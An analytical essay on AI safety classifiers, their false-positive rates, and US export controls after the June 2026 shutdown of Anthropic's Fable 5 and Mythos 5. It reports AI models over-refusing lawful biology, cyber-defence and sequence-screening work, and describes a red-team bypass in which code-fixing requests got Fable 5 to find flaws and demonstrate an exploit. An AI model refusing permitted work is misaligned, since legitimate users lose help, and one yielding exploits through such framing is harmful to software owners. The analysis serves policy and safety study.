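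The classifier correctly identifies 99 percent of lawful requests and 99 percent of malicious ones, but about 91 percent of its blocks fall on lawful users. Lawful requests outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so blocking 1 percent of them produces about ten wrongful blocks for every malicious request. Catching every malicious request would hardly change the proportion. For half the blocks to be correct, the company would have to cut the share of lawful requests it blocks from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

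A safety margin can block many more lawful requests. In the same example, suppose a lower threshold would catch 999 malicious requests instead of 990, but wrongly block 5 percent of lawful requests. The company would stop nine more malicious requests and block 39,960 more lawful ones, or 4,440 for each extra malicious request stopped. That might be reasonable if the nine requests were for help making a pathogen that could start a pandemic, especially if the lawful users still got an answer from a weaker model. It would be much harder to justify if the nine were for help breaking into small online shops.

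Cunningham and colleagues report a far lower rate for their system. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, or 500 in a million, including any malicious queries it caught. Even at this rate, most refusals could be mistaken. If 100 queries in a million were malicious and the system caught 99 of them, the other 401 refusals, about 80 percent of the total, would fall on lawful users.

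### When the attacker and the defender send the same text

Better classifiers can reduce that kind of error, but they cannot distinguish an intruder from an honest customer when both send the same request. Even a classifier that used all the information in the code-fixing request would give each of the 1,000 customers the same 1 percent chance of being malicious. If the company blocked half the requests at random, it would on average stop five intruders and turn away 495 honest customers.

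The company can still use the 1 percent estimate to decide whether to answer everyone or no one. Let p be the chance that a sender is an intruder, H the harm that blocking him would prevent and C the cost of refusing an honest customer. Blocking does less damage overall when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose again that an intrusion costs its victim $200,000 and that an honest customer loses $500 if the company refuses a repair. The expected losses from allowing and refusing repairs are equal when p, the share of requests that come from intruders, is 500 ÷ 200,500, or about 0.25 percent. The actual share is 1 percent, so the company should block everyone.

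This calculation assumes that every intruder would fail without the model. If nine in ten would succeed with another tool, blocking prevents only $20,000 of harm per intruder on average. The break-even point then rises to about 2.4 percent, and the company should answer everyone. A classifier cannot determine from the request what other tools an intruder has.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by their content instead of guessing the user's intent. Its five criteria are how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often lawful users need it. These criteria give a developer clearer reasons for its policy, but everyone who sends the same words still gets the same result.

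With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing its model to search for software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. The company says its new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because of this change. That part of the improvement did not require the classifier to get better at telling users apart. Most of the code-fixing request is now permitted, for the 10 intruders as well as the 990 honest customers. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use programs that demonstrate a flaw to understand and repair it, so blocking exploits still hinders defenders.

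Users can try to resolve the ambiguity by saying they have permission, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that this made refusals more common. The study covered 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. The difference partly reflects the kinds of task involved, but models also refused the same tasks less often without the claims.

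Campbell's group suggests that models may associate claims of permission with attackers, who also make them. Some distrust is sensible because anyone can claim to have permission, but treating the claim as a sign of bad intent penalises honest users for explaining themselves. A company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, to give the claim much weight.

### Refusal rates and costs

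Anthropic's measurements show that classifiers have become much cheaper and less disruptive:

| System | Refusals in real traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% | Not practical for general use |
| Improved version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Successor, 2026 | 0.05% | About 1% |

The last cost figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The improved 2025 version blocked more than 95 percent of a set of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 percent. Testers attacked the 2026 system for more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. No single technique got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

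These are the developer's own results, and they mostly concern weapons that few ordinary users ask about. They provide little evidence about cybersecurity, where lawful and harmful requests overlap much more.

Average refusal rates also don't show that some users are blocked more often than others. Most people who use a chatbot to write emails will never trigger a weapons classifier, but a chemist may do so often. Sharma and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 26 percent on chemistry questions from the graduate-level GPQA dataset, compared with 1.5 percent on those from the more general MMLU exam. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors.

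*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test published on seconds0.pages.dev, found the same concentration. In June 2026, it gave the model 120 harmless exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
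| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The test was small, its author is anonymous, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, a system that blocks a school question about natural selection in giraffes more readily than a virology question sorts poorly by danger. The computer security result shows only that the classifier allowed factual questions. The classifier might have treated a request to examine real code differently.

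Anthropic's August update reduced biology-related blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for how much the classifier misses. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from better sorting and how much from a more permissive classifier.

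The update still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic accepts that biologists and drug developers cannot yet rely on Fable 5 for professional work. It defends the restriction by noting that lawful and harmful research can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier would have to distinguish these projects from weapons work before either had produced anything.

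Biologists have complained that the safeguards also interfere with routine questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, shared a conversation in which Fable 5 refused to list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models how a chemical treatment removes human cells from patient samples so that laboratories can study the microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused, while Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave two of the open-weight answers 85 percent and Opus 5's 75 percent. This was a single question, but the refusal did not keep the information from anyone who could use another model.

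Some refusals can obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports tests in which models were asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 percent of toxin sequences and 37.6 percent of benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences (76.4 percent) but far fewer benign ones (6.6 percent). A refusal does not establish that a sequence is dangerous, so a laboratory that relied on either model would still have to screen the refused sequences another way.

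Computer defenders also lose help with some of their most important tasks. In the competition data, models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of requests overall, but 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware and 43.8 percent of requests to strengthen a system against attack. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. Campbell and colleagues counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. Every request was lawful, so the study could not measure how many attacks the same caution would have prevented.

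*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared several defences and found that the most conservative ones often refused safe requests, while the one with the fewest refusals was less effective at blocking unsafe requests. The same defence also performed differently on different models, so a regulator could not assume that a safeguard tested on one product would work equally well on another.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris complains that Fable 5 now redirects defensive coding work to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added to get the June 2026 export controls lifted flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris and the security professionals' open letter both point out that attackers can use other models, but this is true only for tasks those models can do.

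### Whether safeguards are themselves dual-use

Some safety training also makes a model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions helps it both obey its developer's rules and carry out a user's plan. A company can therefore be partly right when it presents a general improvement as a safety measure.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether chat models that rank higher on general capability also rank higher on safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 models a single capability score, which combined its results on general tests, and correlated the models' capability rankings with their safety rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

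| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of ordinary ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Quality of answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Users' preferences between answers (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, in three tests | −28% to −43% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | −81% to −88% |

The general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the ethics and conversation benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as those tests did. Ren's group concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined had this problem. But more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. The models are now old, and a correlation does not show that safety training caused the capability. Still, the results suggest that developers had to work on jailbreak resistance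 separately instead of expecting it to come with scale.

Classifiers are one way to sort requests, and they depend on capability too. Sharma's team found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. A classifier has to recognise what an answer would let someone do, which requires some knowledge of the subject. For example, to tell a program that crashes from one that takes over a machine, it needs part of the skill the safeguard is meant to restrict.

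Developers may also need dangerous materials to build a safeguard. Anthropic generated training examples for its classifiers with a "helpful-only" model, trained to help users but not to avoid harm. That model wrote harmful requests and harmful answers, and Anthropic also used a model to invent new attacks for the classifiers to learn from. A criminal could use the helpful-only model directly but would have little use for the finished classifier, which only scores text.

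An export rule that exempted everything made for safety would therefore exempt too much. It would exempt the example model's classifier, which adds nothing to the model's hacking score, but also instruction training that makes the model better at every task. If it also exempted the helpful-only model, a foreign laboratory could receive an unguarded model without a licence by saying it wanted to build a classifier.

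## Whether a safeguard changes a model's legal status

A company that puts a classifier in front of a powerful model to block requests for exploits will want officials to judge the product its customers can use. Officials may prefer to judge the underlying weights, which can still produce exploits without the classifier. Older laws on locked or disabled goods support both positions.

### Laws that ignore the lock

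President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Models met the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against those uses.

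Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. They could still sell the models to anyone. When a law requires only disclosure, covering models regardless of their safeguards places little burden on developers. It also closes a loophole, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting by adding a classifier, and would never have to disclose how well the classifier worked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the clause no longer has force.

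Under American firearms law, where the consequences are heavier, a safeguard does not always change a weapon's legal status. The federal definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire, so a disabled machine gun may still count as one. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit applied this definition to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. A 2022 federal rule lists factors for officials to consider, including the time, skill, equipment, parts and money needed to restore the weapon.

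Those considerations suit a model whose weights customers can download. Anyone who receives the example model's weights together with its classifier can delete the classifier in a minute. Undoing refusal training takes more training but seldom requires facilities comparable to a machine shop.

A model that never learned the dangerous subject is a different case, because there is no ability to restore. Similarly, firearms law generally does not treat an ordinary semi-automatic rifle as a machine gun just because a gunsmith could convert it, but it does cover parts made for the conversion. A law on AI models could likewise control an adapter that supplies the missing knowledge without controlling the original model.

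### A law that counts the lock

Under the encryption rules, a locked product can have a different status from an unlocked one. ECCN 5A002 covers encryption that a customer can use, or can switch on by any means other than a secure mechanism controlled by the manufacturer. A company can build strong encryption into a router, ship the router with the encryption switched off, and sell a licence key that works only for that router or that customer. Until the customer has the key, the encryption does not bring the router under the entry. The key can itself be a controlled item, because it turns an uncontrolled product into a controlled one.

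This arrangement resembles an online model like the one in the example, because customers never hold the weights and only the company can switch off the classifier. A rule copied from the encryption entry would leave the service uncontrolled when the classifier is on and require a licence for accounts without it.

Getting past a classifier is only partly like using a licence key. The key switches encryption on completely, while a trick that works once on a classifier may fail on the next request. If officials took "any means" literally, the whole service would become controlled as soon as one customer obtained one answer that the classifier should have blocked.

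The encryption approach also works badly for downloadable weights, because every customer controls the safeguard and the company cannot repair it. The firearms approach is more realistic there. Even for an online model, the company holds a copy without the safeguard, and a thief who stole the weights would get them without the classifier. A law on how securely a company stores its weights should therefore ignore the classifier, while a law on what customers may use can reasonably take it into account.

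### The release and shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic sold access to one model in two versions. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with weaker ones, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a single unnamed person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. The government has its own account of that period.

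Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities. But a safeguard that forbids searches while allowing repairs leaves an opening for code-fixing requests, and that opening has little to do with the classifier's quality.

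On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for the company to give either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, including from Americans the letter did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

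### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official gave the more practical reason that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The official added that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

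David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to allow the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Recklessness might justify acting quickly against a company, but it isn't evidence of what the model can do.

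Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After two more weeks of work, it published a comparison with weaker models. Three of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. It names eight, including its small Haiku 4.5.

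These results would greatly weaken the government's case, but they depend on Anthropic's own account. The company ran the tests and chose the models while two of its products were off the market. Some outside support comes from a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The researcher was quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the controls. The security professionals' open letter also supported Anthropic, but a signature doesn't show that the signer repeated the tests.

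### How the controls ended

Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, became available again while Fable 5 still needed a licence. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

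A rule based on the encryption entry would have done the opposite, controlling the less guarded version and leaving the guarded one uncontrolled. Lutnick's use of "safeguards" makes sense only if it includes the choice of customers. A classifier may be less necessary for a known group of companies that defend power grids or banks than for the general public.

On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement that Miller quotes, Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 no longer required a licence either, but Anthropic continued to offer it only to approved organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

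Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms, and it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If so, the new block may do little to keep those flaws from an intruder, while an honest programmer whose request is blocked gets help from a weaker model.

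Anthropic also reports in its announcement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the new classifier cannot be the whole reason the models needed a licence on 12 June but not on 30 June, because the government's testers already thought highly of the old safeguards.

Anthropic's promises may explain more of the change in the models' legal status than the safeguards do. Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or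 appeal. The models' legal status therefore depends on the company's conduct as well as on the safeguards.

### The two legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The statute supports the form of the letter, because one of its examples of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence.

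The section applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed this process and on what basis it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that the action had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He was describing is-informed letters in general, and his answer does not show that the government had ever identified these models, or models like them, as an emerging technology.

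The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS does not have to identify an emerging technology first. It lets BIS tell a company that certain exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The government could answer that a control limited to Russia and China would be easy to evade, because an intelligence service could use a Canadian's login, but the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost anything sold through online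 accounts.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Section 4817 covers technology, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify any item whose development, production or use requires the models.

Calling a model software would create another problem for the government. The rule on foreign nationals inside the United States covers technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) but not object code (the form of a program that a computer runs). Weights look more like object code, because people cannot read them. If a court agreed, the rule would not apply to the models.

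As the National Law Review explains, ECCN 4E091, which classified model weights as technology, was still in the regulations in June 2026, but BIS was not enforcing it. Even an order under that entry would not have cut off Fable 5's foreign customers, because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers.

### Whether remote access is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Controlling dangerous answers would not explain a ban on translation and bookkeeping. As Anthropic described it, the letter covered all use, which is the hardest of the three to justify.

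BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown says they remain on the BIS website. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic "releases" the model to that customer.

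The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The government could argue that if enough answers can transfer the ability, access to the model amounts to a slow release of it.

In response, the essay cites the EAR's rule on object code. Handing over object code inside the United States does not count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also requires far more responses from the model than an ordinary customer requests. The risk of distillation is a good reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts, but a weak reason to count one programmer's account as an export of the model.

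The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The vote suggests that the House did not consider the existing power clear, but it is limited evidence of what the earlier statute means, because only one chamber voted and legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt.

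Treating access as release could also undermine the export control. The EAR exclude software that a company has made available to the public without restricting its further spread, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic might have used this exclusion. To show that there was an export, the government must treat opening an account as releasing the model, but then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up. The government could reply that the public never received the model without restriction, because Anthropic places conditions on accounts.

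The consequences would extend beyond Anthropic. Many companies connect AI models to their internal tools, and an employee may not know which model handles a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign colleague's use of such a tool might alone count as an export by the company.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

On 23 June, one customer in that position, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, saying that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada.

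Legion argues that the order exceeds the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency-powers act, which underlies many American sanctions, bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion says this exemption protects the model's answers. The exemption matters only if the government relies on that act, which the June letter did not cite.

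Reports of the case cover its filing but mention no ruling. A week after Legion sued, the Commerce Department withdrew the order the company wanted cancelled, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Commerce withdrew the order voluntarily and kept the right to impose it again. Courts sometimes continue with such cases, because a defendant could otherwise stop whenever someone sued and resume afterwards. If the court dismisses the suit as moot, the question of whether remote access is an export will stay open until Commerce sends another letter.

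Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach for next time. Once officials know which technical properties concern them, BIS could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that do not yet have a regular entry. Other developers would then know what was likely to make a model subject to export controls.

### A scale for the severity of a bypass

The June dispute was partly about whether the bypass was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic divides jailbreaks into minor ones (which unlock requests that were probably harmless), narrow harmful ones (which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour) and universal ones. It considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

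Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each bypass on four criteria. The last column applies them to Amazon's technique, using Anthropic's account of it.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster | Low |
| Breadth | Works for a few narrow tasks | Works for many targets or methods of attack | Low |
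| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known | Higher once the news was out |

The announcement does not explain how to combine the scores, and the method could decide the result. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and a bypass gets 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 3 for discoverability. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks fairly serious, but multiplying them gives 0. Multiplying is more sensible because a bypass that is easy to find and use does no damage if it adds no capability.

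A shared scale would help governments and companies use the same terms, but developers would benefit from low scores for their own products. An outside body such as CAISI could score the serious cases. It would need the original report and access to the model, and would have to test more than the examples in the report.

### A standard of absolute resistance

A government could demand that nobody be able to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can achieve this today and argues that applying the June decision to everyone would stop all new releases of leading models. Reddie, who has no product to sell, also considers the standard unattainable. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is "never a permanent, foolproof fix". He also dislikes the alternatives because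 he thinks overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign substitutes.

A safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail when attempts are repeated. If a classifier stops 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that monitors use may close the account long before the thousandth. But a model with hundreds of millions of users will face far more than 1,000 attempts in total.

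Testers also cannot confirm that a safeguard will resist every attack, because they can only find a bypass or fail to find one in the time they have. If every safeguard eventually fails, a law that stops giving credit for a safeguard after its first failure will end up treating guarded and unguarded models alike. It would have the same effect as the clause in Executive Order 14110, except that a company would lose its right to sell the model instead of having to file a report.

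It may still be reasonable to require a safeguard to resist nearly every attempt to bypass it when a single success could be catastrophic, as with instructions for a pathogen that could start a pandemic. In such cases, removing the knowledge from the model's weights would be more promising than relying on a classifier, but developers cannot do the same with the ability to find software flaws.

### A standard of added capability

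A government could instead ask what a bypass lets someone do that they could not already do with other tools. Anthropic based its defence on this question, and House members similarly asked whether the ability is unique to these models and whether Commerce has evaluated other models against the same standard. This approach fits the purpose of export control reasonably well, and BIS reasoned similarly when it exempted closed models from 4E091 if they were weaker than the best open-weight models.

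But Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer the question. It tested weaker models on the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5, and a task that every model can do cannot show which model is strongest. The same bypass might reveal flaws in harder programs that every weaker model would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but a government would want that claim tested on difficult targets.

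A better test would give 100 well-defended programs to Mythos 5, to Fable 5 with the bypass, and to the best alternative model. Suppose Mythos 5 finds serious flaws in 60 of them and the alternative finds them in 28. If Fable 5 with the bypass finds them in 30, the bypass adds almost nothing to what the alternative already offers. If it finds them in 55, the safeguard has failed in the way the government feared, even if all the examples in the original report were trivial.

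Officials also have to choose which alternative to compare a model against. GPT-5.5 is an online service whose owner can close accounts and tighten safeguards, so an intruder cannot count on keeping access. A model that people have already downloaded is a more reliable comparison. According to the National Law Review, CAISI estimated in July that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap in hacking ability is similar, a control based on added capability would be justified for only a few months. The control could still be worthwhile if defenders used that time to fix vulnerabilities, as the official who spoke to Axios intended.

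The baseline for comparison can also rise over time. Suppose the law controls any model that scores at least 10 points above the best available tool, and each new release scores 9 points higher than the last. After five releases, the best available tool has gained 45 points without any model needing a licence. Comparing new models only with downloadable ones would slow the rise but not stop it if developers kept publishing stronger weights. An added-capability standard therefore probably also needs an absolute limit for the most dangerous abilities.

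### The example model with and without its classifier

Suppose again that an export entry covers hacking products that score at least 70 on a benchmark. The example model, with its adapter and harness, scores 75 when the classifier is off. With the classifier on, it scores 20, and the best known bypass raises that to 61. The best tool that anyone can download scores 58. The company might sell online access or a copy that customers run themselves. A customer with a copy can delete the classifier.

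| Standard | Online access | Copy that customers run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the classifier and apply the limit of 70 | Licence needed, at 75 | Licence needed, at 75 |
| Require absolute resistance | Licence needed, since a bypass exists | Licence needed |
| Control a gain of 10 points over existing tools | No licence, with a gain of 3 | Licence needed, with a gain of 17 |

Only the added-capability standard treats the two products differently, and the difference matches what an intruder would get from each. It is also the only standard that rewards the company for maintaining the classifier.

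However, the online service's status could change overnight if someone found a bypass. If the bypass raised the score to 72, the gain would be 14 points and the company would need a licence for its foreign customers. The company might be able to repair the classifier within days, so a law could allow a short period for repairs before requiring the licence. It could reserve immediate suspension of access for cases where intruders were already using the bypass to cause serious harm. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. Anthropic and the government still disagree about, among other things, whether the company had already wasted an earlier chance to fix the problem.

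## Controls on users and end uses

A law can also control who gets a tool and what they do with it, instead of restricting the tool itself. This suits the code-fixing request because honest customers and intruders differ in who they are and whose code they have. States already regulate poisons this way because industry depends on many chemicals that can kill.

### The purpose rule for chemicals

The OPCW is the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The treaty text on its website defines all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the purpose.

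Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention write its permitted purposes into their own laws. Kiribati's act, available from PacLII, a database of Pacific law, begins its list with industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical work. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) also mentions law enforcement, including domestic riot control, and military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. These military purposes include fuelling a missile with a poisonous propellant.

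Chlorine disinfects drinking water. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. No test of the gas could separate the two uses, but the Chemical Weapons Convention separates them by intended purpose.

The rule on quantities makes a stated purpose easier to check. A laboratory that tests shellfish for saxitoxin, a natural nerve poison, needs only a tiny amount of the pure toxin for comparison. If it holds a kilogram, inspectors have good reason to doubt its stated purpose.

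The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals, but the lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit. The lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Members agreed to add them the next year, but the treaty's ban on any toxic chemical intended as a weapon already covered them. A law on AI models could use a similar purpose-based rule for dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to list.

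A rule this broad can also cover trivial cases. American prosecutors used the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and letterbox and given her a minor burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her local crime.

### What a seller must know

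Export law applies to sellers, who may not know what a buyer intends. The American end-use controls, in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), can cover even an ordinary pump if it is going to a weapons programme. Articles 4 and 5 of the European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation set similar controls. The table gives a simplified version of both.

| Rule | Use or user | If the seller knows | If the government informs the seller |
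|---|---|---|---|
| EAR 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| EAR 744.22 | Military-intelligence users in listed countries | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| EU Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, parts for arms exported without permission | Seller must notify the authorities, who decide | Licence needed |
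| EU Article 5 | Surveillance items for internal repression or serious human-rights violations | Seller must notify the authorities, who decide | Licence needed |

The last column covers "is informed" letters like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. A government with secret intelligence about a buyer can use such a letter to stop a sale without publishing the intelligence.

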